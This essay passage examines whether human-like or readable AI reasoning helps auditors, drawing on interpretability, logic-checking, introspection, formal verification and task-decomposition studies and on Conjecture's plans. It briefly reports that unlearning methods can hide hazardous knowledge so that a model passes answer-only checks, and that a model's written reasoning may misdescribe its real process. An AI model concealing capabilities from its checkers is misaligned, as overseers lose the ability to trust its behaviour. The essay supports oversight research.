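In four randomised experiments with 3,800 members of the public, people who could see a model's formula were better at predicting the model's estimates only if the formula was short, and they were often worse at correcting its mistakes (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied features such as floor area by fixed amounts and added up the results.

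Being able to predict what such a model will output is different from catching its mistakes. Suppose a hypothetical model adds $300,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. It would price a 700-square-foot apartment at $1 million with one bathroom and $1.6 million with three. Anyone who can see the formula can work out both prices. But if the apartment has only one bedroom, few buyers would pay an extra $600,000 for two more bathrooms. Nothing in the formula points to this problem, and someone busy checking the multiplication may not think about the bedrooms.

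The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the model predicted the same prices in every version. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model. After practising on ten apartments, participants guessed the model's prediction for each of twelve more, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

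People guessed the model's predictions best when they saw the two-feature formula and worst when they saw the eight-feature formula. On ordinary apartments, the two-feature group did not follow the model's advice significantly more closely than people who saw no formula and were told that the model used eight features, although following it more closely would have improved their estimates. On the two odd apartments, people who saw a formula were less likely to correct the model's mistake, and the later experiments investigated why.

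| Experiment | What the researchers changed | How well people corrected the model on the odd apartments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | They scaled the prices down to typical US levels | Again worse with a visible formula |
| 3 | Participants estimated each price before seeing the model, then again afterwards | People who saw a formula did better than in the first two experiments |
| 4 | Some participants saw a note pointing out the odd layout | Worse with a visible formula if there was no note, but almost no difference if there was one |

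Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the formula gave people too much to take in, so they overlooked the bathrooms. The fourth experiment supports this explanation, because a note about the layout removed almost all of the difference. The evidence from the third experiment is weaker, because it compares people in separate experiments that may have differed in other ways. But it does suggest an easy precaution, which is to judge a case before looking at the program's reasons.

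People who saw the two-feature formula could predict the model better, and predicting a system is one of the five audit tasks, so these results don't show that opaque models are safer. But the same display made it harder for people to find the model's faults. A company that showed how well people could predict its system would therefore not have shown that they could find its faults.

### Looking for the plan that fails

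The apartment model made mistakes on particular cases, but an auditor may instead have to read a set of rules and decide whether they would ever allow something bad to happen. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can do this. (This is Kevin Leahy of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, not Connor Leahy of Conjecture.) The researchers first looked for existing evidence. Of 25 papers that claimed or assumed that people can understand rules in formal logic, none had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

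Their own experiment used a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into the red team's players, who did not move. Participants saw the starting positions and some rules for blue's plan. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win.

Suppose the rules require blue to stay away from red at all times and to reach the flag within 20 moves. Blue could obey them by collecting the flag and carrying it home, or by collecting the flag and standing still. The rules are faulty because the second plan doesn't win. A participant who stopped looking after finding the first plan would approve them.

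The 62 participants each checked 30 sets of rules. For each set, they could answer that the rules were sound, that no plan could satisfy them, or that they allowed blue to lose. On average, 45% of their answers were correct. Half the sets were sound, so a person who approved every set without reading it would have scored about 50%.

Participants mostly made the kind of error that should worry an auditor, accepting rules that allowed blue to lose. They were right significantly more often than wrong when the rules were sound, but wrong more often than right when the rules were faulty. Siu and colleagues suggest that many participants looked for one winning plan, as in the example, instead of considering every plan the rules permitted.

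Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Here again, how much people liked an explanation was a poor guide to how useful it was. The result also suggests that working out what a set of rules allows is harder than reading each rule.

### Would skilled auditors do better?

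Neither of these experiments closely resembles a professional audit. Participants in the apartment study earned $2.50 for a short online task, and most participants in the other study had little or no background in formal logic. By contrast, the six experts who checked XCON's configurations spent eight hours on their first order. A professional auditor could also run test cases, search the rules and consult colleagues. So the experiments may understate what skilled people can do with readable reasons.

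Some evidence supports this view. In the capture-the-flag study, people who were more familiar with formal logic tended to score higher, although the correlation was modest (0.28). Siu and colleagues also describe earlier work by Rick Vinter on computer scientists who used the formal language Z. Their years of experience predicted their accuracy better than the kind of training they had. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly.

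Tools can also help people find errors. A one-line note removed most of the disadvantage in the apartment study, and Wallace's reports helped Soar programmers identify faults faster. In the small VISTA study, explanations also helped people notice when a simulated pilot did the right thing for the wrong reason.

But the 13 capture-the-flag participants who were familiar with formal logic were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. If an auditor were like this, their confidence would not help anyone tell which approvals to doubt. Vinter's computer scientists sometimes abandoned formal reasoning for everyday assumptions, particularly when a specification mentioned things from the real world. Ye and Johnson's participants were professional auditors, but explanations still made them more willing to accept a program's conclusions.

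Siu and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment on a related logic by Ben Greenman and others. The participants, who were students on a logic course and researchers with experience of that logic, did better than the capture-the-flag players, but their task was easier. They had to judge, yes or no, whether a given sequence of events obeyed a rule. Even so, when the sequence broke the rule, correct answers did not significantly outnumber wrong ones in one group.

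The short experiments may also make errors look easier to find than they are. Each set of capture-the-flag rules contained 17 to 49 symbols, so a participant could see it all at once, and half of the sets were faulty. XCON had 6,200 rules, and an auditor might read hundreds of sound ones before reaching a bad one. Someone inclined to approve rules when half are faulty may be even more inclined to approve them when almost all are sound.

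Siu and colleagues point out that experts in formal logic usually practise constructing rules, not finding ways around them. They suggest borrowing training methods from auditing, quality assurance and law, where people look for violations. Their experiment did not test this. It also predates the recent language models that write out their reasoning. People checking that reasoning face a further difficulty, because it may not accurately describe what produced the answer.

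A fairer test would give experienced auditors several days with a realistic system in which someone else had planted faults. All the auditors would have the same tools for running cases, but only half could read the system's reasons. The researchers would count the faults each group found, the sound parts they wrongly rejected, and the hours they spent. MYCIN's developers had most of what this test needs, including readable rules, a library of cases and a tool for tracing errors. But they used blind ratings to evaluate the advice and a staged fault to demonstrate the tool.

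The existing experiments do give some guidance on how to use readable reasons. An auditor of the vaccine program could read each test box's log and write down "accept" or "reject" before seeing the program's decision. For the box that fell to −5 °C, an auditor who knew about vaccines would write "reject" and then find that the program had accepted it. The explanation then becomes useful because it shows that the program checked only the highest temperature, so the auditor can trace the disagreement to a missing rule, as the expert did with TEIRESIAS.

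## Does likeness to human thought itself help?

Soar, ACT-R and NEOMYCIN all combine readable rules with some likeness to human thought, so their records don't show which of the two helps an auditor. Conjecture's argument works only if the likeness itself helps, because it assumes people know human reasoning well enough to notice when it goes wrong. Psychologists have tested something close to this assumption by asking people why they had just made a choice, then comparing their answers with what had influenced the choice.

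### Sincere reasons that were wrong

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it. In a similar survey, 378 people who chose among four different nightgowns also favoured the right-hand end.

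In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Some pairs were meant to influence their answers in a later task. For example, a student who had learned "ocean–moon" might be more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Eight such pairs doubled the average frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

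Some of those reasons may have been true. If 20 students in 100 said "Tide" after learning the pair, about 10 of them would have said it anyway. But a student couldn't tell whether he was one of those 10, and neither could anyone listening to him.

Nisbett and Wilson also gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how strongly the scene affected readers, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the effect. Students who had read the shorter version and saw the passage only afterwards predicted almost exactly the same thing. Those who had read the full scene knew no more about the passage's effect on them than those who were guessing.

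Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people often explain their own judgements by asking what would plausibly cause such a judgement. These explanations are right when the real cause is obvious. Agreement about a reason is therefore weak evidence that it was the real cause. If a pharmacist says she rejected a box because the courier was late, and a colleague finds that convincing, both may be relying on the same general belief about late couriers.

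The experiments have weaknesses. The researchers picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that the review of earlier research was selective, and that participants may have responded to what they thought the experimenters wanted. Nisbett and Wilson also don't say that people can never report their reasoning accurately.

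### Explaining a choice nobody made

Most of those experiments compared groups, so they could rarely show that a particular person's reason was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to do this. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph the person had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it.

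Each person saw 15 pairs, three of them with a swap. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting those they mentioned afterwards, they noticed at most 26%. They were no better at noticing when the two women looked very different. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that people noticed but were afraid to say so.

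Independent raters, who did not know which photographs had been swapped, found people's explanations for swapped photographs just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for unswapped ones. Some explanations cited features that only the wrong photograph had, and those features could not have been reasons for the original choice. Others still included part of the real reason. For example, someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled.

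An AI whose explanations were human-like in this respect would be hard to audit, because it would sound equally sure of its reasons whether or not they had affected the decision. But choosing a face is a matter of taste, and people seldom need to work out reasons for it. That differs from the thinking a pharmacist does when comparing a reading of 11 °C with a limit of 8 °C.

### When thinking aloud works

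Ericsson and Simon argue in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report some of their thinking reliably if researchers ask for the right thing at the right time. On their account, people who think aloud put into words whatever they are attending to. If a researcher later asks about something they never attended to, they have no memory of it and must infer an answer. The shoppers had probably never thought about the position of the stockings.

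People can report their thoughts most directly when those thoughts are already in words. Someone multiplying 47 by 6 might say "40 times 6 is 240, 7 times 6 is 42, so 282". They have to keep the intermediate results in mind anyway to reach the answer. Someone thinking in pictures must first translate them into words, which adds a step between the thought and the report. The risk of an inaccurate report grows when people are asked to report only certain thoughts, such as the hazards they notice while driving, or to give motives and causes they would not normally think about.

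The timing of a report also affects its accuracy. People forget intermediate steps, and steps they often repeat become automatic, leaving little to report. Someone asked after dozens of trials how they generally do a task may put together a tidy account from whatever they remember. Later experiments found a good deal of forgetting or invention in reports given after a task.

Ericsson and Simon give researchers a way to check even a good report. A person asked whether they broke a problem into smaller goals could say yes without remembering anything. If they instead name particular goals that suit the problem and fit other evidence of how they solved it, the report is much harder to dismiss. An auditor could apply the same standard to a program's account of itself.

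Human reasoning is therefore familiar enough to check when it is slow and deliberate, with intermediate results that the person holds in mind, much like arithmetic on paper. Recognising a face, recalling a name and using a well-practised skill don't qualify. This fits the MYCIN physicians who couldn't justify rules they followed, and the club chess player who couldn't explain their sense of a good move. Slow, deliberate reasoning is also the easiest kind for a programmer to write out as explicit steps, with or without a theory of the mind. Leahy wanted to leave intuition to language models, and people can't reliably describe even their own intuition.

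### Likeness without readable parts, and the reverse

Sorting systems by the two properties separately gives four groups.

| | Resembles human thought | Not designed to resemble it |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit, readable parts** | Soar agents, ACT-R models | Decision tables, machine-checked proofs, verified software |
| **Opaque parts** | Maia (chess), Centaur (psychology experiments) | Large neural networks studied with interpretability tools |

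The table allows a rough comparison of the audit tasks each combination supports. Because these systems do different jobs, it can't replace a fair test in which auditors search for planted faults in two equally capable systems.

Soar and ACT-R are good for tracing decisions, but the features they borrow from psychology mostly make auditing harder. Soar agents can't read their own rules, and ACT-R models forget and are subject to random noise.

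Decision tables have no such features. They give an action for each combination of conditions, much like the tables that ONCOCIN's checker produced. An auditor can predict a decision by finding the matching entry, and can compare the old table with the new one after a change. Blank entries show combinations the program can't handle, but a decision table, like ONCOCIN's tables, has no column for a condition nobody thought of. People don't normally think by surveying every combination at once, but they can easily check a small table.

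Developers of verified software write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and construct a proof that the program obeys it in every case the specification covers. A separate program checks each step of the proof. The auditor has to read the specification and trust the checker, but doesn't have to read the proof.

Suppose the specification for the vaccine program were "never accept a box whose log went outside 2 °C to 8 °C". Any attempt to prove that the program meets it would fail, because the box that fell to −5 °C is a counterexample. The developers would find the missing rule without waiting for such a box to arrive. But if the specification were only "never accept a box whose log went above 8 °C", the proof would succeed and the program would still accept the frozen vaccine. Whoever checks the specification still has to know that vaccines must not freeze,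 but they have only one sentence to check.

The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. By 2009 its developers had proved that about 8,700 lines of code met their specification. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, and the work took roughly 20 person-years. An auditor doesn't need to reason in steps like those, which no human does. The developers also listed the proof's assumptions, including that the hardware worked correctly, so an auditor could see where the guarantee stopped.

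Independent tests provide evidence that such proofs prevent faults. Researchers at the University of Utah tested compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, by feeding them randomly generated programs. By 2011 they had found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. The errors they found in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, were in parts that the proof did not cover. No test of MYCIN, Soar or ACT-R gives comparable evidence about hidden faults.

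After a change, a computer can re-check the whole proof, though people may have to repair it first. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that language models are making formal verification feasible at a much larger scale, which should reduce the work. People may still miss errors when they read the specification, as people did when they approved faulty plans for capture the flag. For a program like MYCIN, the hard part would be specifying good medical advice. A proof that the vaccine program never accepts a warm box does not explain why it rejected today's box, so the auditor would still need a trace.

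### Maia and Centaur

Conjecture wanted a program that was good at chess for the same reasons humans are. Maia, a set of chess programs that Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced in 2020, plays humanlike moves, but its output includes no reasons for them. Most chess programs look for the best move, while Maia is a neural network that predicts the move a person would play. Its developers trained nine versions, each on online games between players of a different strength. At their best, these versions predict a player's exact move slightly more than half the time, more often than conventional chess programs do. They also reproduce many of the mistakes typical of players at each level.

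A coach who knows how club players go wrong would have some idea of where the program was likely to go wrong too. But the coach could not trace a move to its causes, because the network contains no readable plan. There is also some evidence that its procedure differs from a strong player's. Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues found that adding a search through future moves to a network trained on human games made it play better and predict strong players more accurately. Strong players presumably look ahead in ways the network alone doesn't capture.

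Centaur covers much more of human behaviour. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues built it by training an existing language model on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments (*Nature*, 2025). In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than psychologists' specialised models did. It also predicted choices in some unfamiliar versions of the tasks, such as a known task with a new cover story.

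Critics questioned whether these predictions reveal much about how people think. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test, where people typically manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for several tasks with an order to always give the same answer. Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices in some of the tasks, which suggests that it relied on patterns in the recorded answers instead of understanding the task.

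The digit result matters to an auditor who hopes that a human-like system will also have human limits. Centaur matched people's choices across a huge range of experiments, yet its memory was not limited as theirs is. An auditor could not infer its limits elsewhere from its human-like behaviour in the cases researchers tested. A system like Maia or Centaur gives an auditor rough predictions in familiar cases and some idea of which mistakes to expect. The other audit tasks are as hard as they are with any opaque network.

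### Reading networks that nobody designed to be read

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained networks. These networks are made up of neurons, small units that each turn the numbers they receive into one output number. For years the standard view was that a single neuron often responds to unrelated concepts. In one famous example, a neuron in an image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore trained a second network to separate the concepts in the first and studied that one, which left auditors with two networks to check.

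In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread such examples. He now thinks the famous neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an MIT Technology Review article. He believes neurons usually spread from one idea to related ones. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, he estimates that about 90% have one main job in the language model Qwen3-32B, and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

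Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%. An auditor could accept both the 90% and the 0.01% figures, because knowing what most parts respond to is very different from knowing what they do together.

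A more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Distinguishing them from similar passages that don't activate the neuron would be harder, though, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

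*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron adds the name "John" for two unrelated topics, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

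These findings help most with tracing and with re-checking a changed system. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons work as well as the separately trained concepts for picking out a small set of parts behind a model's answer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the Anthropic researchers compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the retraining had hidden. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so someone who tested only the model's answers could easily have approved the change.

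The size of a model's computation is still a problem for auditors. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs to process each token (a word or piece of a word) almost as well as it does with all of them. In the Gemma 3 family, this rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. At one second per neuron, an auditor would need about 80 hours to check a single token in the largest model. Software can do much of that reading, but then the auditor has to trust its summaries.

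Two leading teams have also given up full understanding as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards uses such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Investigators can find those causes after an incident with only a partial understanding of the network, but they would need a much fuller one to state in advance what a model will do or what it cannot handle.

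### What likeness adds and what it hides

A system that uses the same concepts as its auditor is easier to question. MYCIN's medical terms helped doctors for this reason, but a decision table or a specification that used the same terms would help them too. The neurons that researchers describe often correspond to recognisable subjects, such as the *Titanic*, although nobody designed them to. Shared vocabulary is a reason to build systems out of human concepts, but the procedure that uses those concepts could still be quite unlike a person's.

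A more direct benefit of likeness is that the program's mistakes would be familiar. Pharmacies already have routines for catching human error, such as asking a second person to check an order, and these could also be used on a program that made the same kinds of mistakes. But the checker may have the same blind spots as the program. If the program stopped checking once it had found one winning plan, as many people in the capture-the-flag study seem to have done, it would leave in the same faults those people overlook. A strange mistake, such as a prescription for minus two tablets, is far easier to catch than a slightly excessive dose.

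Human-sized steps are easier to take in, but the designer of any explicit system can limit how many facts each step uses. The steps of a machine-checked proof are often smaller than those a person would write down. Reasoning in smaller steps also takes more of them, as in the ACT-R model of the radar operator.

Likeness can also mislead, because people are quick to supply a motive. A doctor might have read a suspected diagnosis into the order of MYCIN's questions, which was arbitrary. Nisbett and Wilson's results suggest that this is hard to resist because people can be satisfied with a plausible cause even for their own choices. Suppose a program that reasons much as a pharmacist does rejects a box that happens to be late. "Late boxes are often spoiled" would seem a natural explanation, and an auditor might look no further. If the program resembled nothing familiar, the auditor would have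 no obvious explanation and more reason to run a test. None of these experiments compared how auditors do on human-like and unfamiliar systems, so how often this happens is unknown.

Defenders of Conjecture's plan can reasonably reply to the research on introspection that nobody would need to rely on a cognitive emulation's memory of its reasons, because the system would record each step as it took it. Auditors could also pause the system, copy it, restore it to an earlier state and run it again with one thing changed. Psychologists can't do this with a person, so they had to compare students who had learned "ocean–moon" with students who hadn't, and couldn't tell which individuals the words had influenced. An auditor could delete the pair from a copy's memory, keep any random numbers the same, and see whether the copy still answered "Tide".

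Debrief tested the reasons of simulated pilots in this way, and Anthropic's researchers switch neurons off for a similar purpose. Because the method works on both human-like and alien systems, it is an argument for auditing software instead of people, but not for making software think like a person. The owner must also give the auditor a working copy of the system, along with the exact inputs and stored memory from the time of the decision. If the system learns as it works, the owner has to save that memory before it changes.

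## Can language models be built into human-like steps that can be checked?

Leahy suggested using language models for intuition. To do this, a builder writes an ordinary program that sets out the reasoning steps and calls a language model only for small, defined ones. The program determines which question the model gets, which text comes with it, and what happens to the answer. Conjecture described this to customers as building AI by component, "using LLMs sparingly".

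### A program that reads a study

Suppose a health agency wants to know whether a trial supports the claim that a supplement lowers blood pressure in people with high blood pressure. An invented program could work through the paper like this:

| Step | Done by | What an auditor can read | What stays inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Split the paper into paragraphs | Code | Everything | Nothing |
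| 2. Decide whether each paragraph reports a blood pressure result | Model | Each paragraph and the answer | Why it said yes or no |
| 3. Copy out the sentence with the main result | Model | The paragraphs it had and the sentence it chose | Why it chose that sentence |
| 4. Check that the sentence really is in the paper | Code | Everything | Nothing |
| 5. Check that the whole range of likely effects is a fall | Code | Everything | Nothing |
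| 6. Decide whether the participants had high blood pressure | Model | The passages it had and the answer | How it interpreted them |
| 7. Answer "supports" if steps 5 and 6 both gave yes | Code | Everything | Nothing |

The trial found a fall of 4 points, with a likely range of 1 to 7, so step 5 gives yes. Its participants were healthy students rather than patients, so step 6 should give no. If the program answers "supports", an auditor can quickly see that step 6 went wrong, read the passages the model was given, and rerun that step with a clearer question. But the auditor can't see why the model treated healthy students as patients.

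Other mistakes would be harder to find. If step 2 skips a paragraph that corrects the main result, every later step will look sound, because the correction never reaches them. The program also has no step that checks how many participants dropped out. This is the same kind of gap as the vaccine program's missing rule about freezing, and an auditor would need to know about clinical trials to notice it.

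### Judging an argument in pieces

Before language models were good enough for such steps, Ought (2020) tested the idea with people. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a case for the claim, true or not, from smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that might undermine each step. Each judge saw a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four judges rated each step, and one bad step was enough to reject the claim.

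People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. When the judges saw the fullest version of the arguments, they accepted 11 of the 49 claims, 10 of which were true, but they rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. They were right about 69% of the claims, and would have been right about 51% by rejecting every claim.

Ought chose the scoring settings after seeing the results, and they were so strict that, in effect, one judge who rated a step below about 23% could cause a claim to be rejected. Ought reports accuracy of 59% and 55% at two other settings. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps and tended to believe what they read, rating even false claims above 50% on average. Many participants in the capture-the-flag study had the same tendency to approve.

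Some errors came from the division itself. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer was insulting adults. Remarks scattered through the review, including a mention that one activist was a college graduate, made their age clear, but no short quotation did. In another case, the reviewer was glad about a film's artistic treatment of history, but four smaller claims seemed to establish that the reviewer was glad its political statement had spread around the world. The judges missed the gap, and the second expert could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotations in reply and no sentence in the review showed what was missing.

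In a later experiment, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had two language models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges who followed the entire debate were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for those who had no help. These accuracy figures aren't comparable with the earlier experiment's, because the task and the debaters were different. But a judge who sees both sides of a whole argument can at least ask how its parts fit together.

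### Finding the placebo

By 2022 Ought was giving such steps to language models in Elicit, its research assistant for people reviewing scientific papers. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) describe in *Iterated Decomposition* how they improved these programs. They ran a simple version on papers for which they had the right answers and looked through a record of every model call to find the step that had failed. Then they improved that step or split it into smaller steps, and ran the program again. They built a viewer, ICE, that shows each call with its inputs and output and the code that made the call.

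One task was to say whether a medical trial had used a placebo and, if so, what the placebo was. The simple version picked the paragraph that seemed most relevant and had a model answer from that. It correctly identified whether there was a placebo in 71% of 48 papers and described the placebo correctly in 25% of 20. The record showed that errors usually came from the choice of paragraph rather than from the model's reading of it. In all 14 papers where the program wrongly found no placebo, it had picked the wrong paragraph.

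The improved program followed the researchers' own way of reading. One branch identified and described the groups in the trial, then checked whether any looked like a placebo group and whether participants could have told which group they were in. Another branch checked each paragraph for signs of a placebo and combined the results. Accuracy rose to 98% for identifying whether there was a placebo and 65% for describing it.

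Reppert and colleagues read the records and found that almost all the improvement on the yes-or-no question came from the branch that went through every paragraph. The branch that reasoned about the groups contributed almost nothing because, whenever it found a likely placebo group, it also inferred that participants might have guessed their group, and so returned "unclear". This branch was the more elaborate piece of human-like reasoning, and anyone who read only its plan would probably have thought it important.

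They also wrote a keyword program with no model in it. It answered "no placebo" if the paper contained words such as "open-label", and otherwise "placebo" if it found words such as "placebo". It was right for 94% of the papers, only two fewer than the improved program. An auditor could read it in a minute, though it hardly resembles human reasoning. But only 10% of its descriptions of the placebo were correct, so that harder question needed the model.

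Another task was to find how many participants in each group of a trial had kept to the treatment. The simple version scored 53%. Most of its errors were wrong answers of "not mentioned", and all 51 of these occurred because the chosen paragraph didn't contain information given elsewhere in the paper. Better paragraph selection and better examples for the model raised the score to 70%. This is only 11 points above the 59% that a program would have scored by always answering "not mentioned", because the papers gave no information for 79 of the 135 groups. Even when the researchers supplied the right paragraphs, the simple version's model reached only 77%.

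Adding a sensible step did not always help. In one version, the program reread all the paragraphs it had selected and kept only those it needed, as a careful reader might. Accuracy on this task fell from 61% to 54%. Reppert and colleagues could discover this because they had the correct answers, which an outside auditor usually lacks. The auditor would have to recognise a bad step by reading it.

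### Fifty steps, each 99% reliable

Dividing a task into steps creates more places for it to go wrong, and small error rates add up, as they did in Cyc's long arguments. If a program has 50 steps, each step is right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, about 61% of runs (0.99⁵⁰) have no errors. If a run has exactly one error and an auditor reads five of the 50 steps at random, the auditor has a 10% chance of reading the faulty one.

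Checking each step can make a run without errors much more likely. If the check catches nine errors in ten and the program then redoes those steps correctly, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 50 steps without an error rises to 0.999⁵⁰, or 95%. If the check catches only half the errors, the chance is 78%.

Checks also raise false alarms. If this one flags 5% of correct steps, 1,000 runs will produce about 2,500 false alarms and 450 real ones. A program can redo all the flagged steps, but a person reviewing them would find that about five alarms in six were false, and might soon stop looking closely.

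Another method is to run each step three times and take the majority answer. This reduces the error rate per step to about 0.03% and makes 98.5% of runs clean if the errors are independent. But a model may make the same mistake each time it is asked the same question. If half of its errors repeat in this way, voting can't remove them, and only about 78% of runs will be clean. Code that looks up a quotation in the paper, like step 4 of the invented program, doesn't make the same mistakes as the model, but most judgements can't be checked this way.

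In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues applied voting to a much longer task, the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs between pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system decided each move separately, collecting answers until one had a large enough lead in votes and discarding any that showed signs of confusion, such as a faulty format. It made every move correctly. However, the researchers had given the model a strategy that solves the puzzle, and every move had one right answer. Nobody can write down such a strategy for judging medical evidence, so the remaining errors there include mistakes in the plan, which voting on the steps will not correct.

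The arithmetic also assumes a chain in which every step matters. When a program checks each paragraph for information about a placebo, one wrong answer among sixty may not affect the overall result. A builder can therefore make a program more reliable by using several lines of evidence to answer the same question, but this gives the auditor a longer record to read.

### What Conjecture released

In *2 Years*, from February 2024, Conjecture said it had found its approach to controlling AI after many months of dead ends. It wanted systems that would do "exactly the thing we tell them to do". That December, Leahy and Alfour set out a five-phase route: a platform for running programs that call language models, a new language for writing those programs, ways to combine many small programs, controlled ways to teach a model new knowledge, and finally cognitive emulation.

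The platform, Tactics, was open to the public. Its language, CTAC, was halfway between a programming language and a way of writing instructions for a model. Leahy and Alfour called it "an early proof of concept" and took the idea from Ltac, a language for building machine-checked proofs. A single Ltac command can attempt a step and restore the earlier state if the step fails. They wanted CTAC to have similar commands for language models, including one that would examine the recent record of a run and pause the run for a person if something seemed wrong. People could also review a program before it ran, or read the record afterwards.

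Leahy and Alfour describe a problem with combining small programs that is similar to one XCON's programmers faced. Voyager, a research system from 2023, played Minecraft by having GPT-4 write short pieces of code, which it stored and reused as skills. Anyone could read the code, and some skills were sensible, such as one for crafting a chest. But the collection also came to include "catchFiveFishSafely" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2", which were too specific to be much use for anything else. Leahy and Alfour thought preventing this kind of sprawl was the main problem of their third phase, and they proposed stricter programming languages, measures of complexity and better debugging tools.

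For the fourth phase, they imagined a language model trained on patterns of reasoning but no facts. Builders would add facts one at a time and watch what the model concluded from them, so an auditor would know what had gone into the model. They said it was too expensive for them to build and that they were working on the more modest problem of predicting what an existing model learns from additional training.

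Conjecture's roadmap leaves most of the discussion of human cognition, and how to emulate it, for "another day". The tools it describes in detail would make programs easier to read and control whether or not the steps resembled a person's. Conjecture wrote that cognitive emulation would yield systems "that we can understand and audit and make safe", but the roadmap reports no test of this. Conjecture's product page, *Tactics*, likewise promises that users can "Review every step of the process" but gives no evidence about what reviewers find. In the two weeks after the roadmap came out, Conjecture published two tutorials, both on building simple games.

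In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down. He moved to ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of superintelligent AI, to work on policy as its US executive director. So the most direct attempt to test the claim ended without a published audit of a cognitive emulation. Larger companies have taken up the less ambitious part of the idea. IBM, for example, set a 2026 goal of combining generative AI with traditional software, an approach it calls "generative computing", to make AI more orderly and predictable.

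### Language models inside Soar and ACT-R

Some researchers have started from the cognitive architectures instead. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), Theodore Sumers and colleagues proposed a framework called CoALA. A language agent is a system in which a model takes actions as well as writing text, and CoALA describes it in terms familiar to Soar's programmers. The agent has a working memory and long-term memories for events, facts and procedures. In each cycle it proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out.

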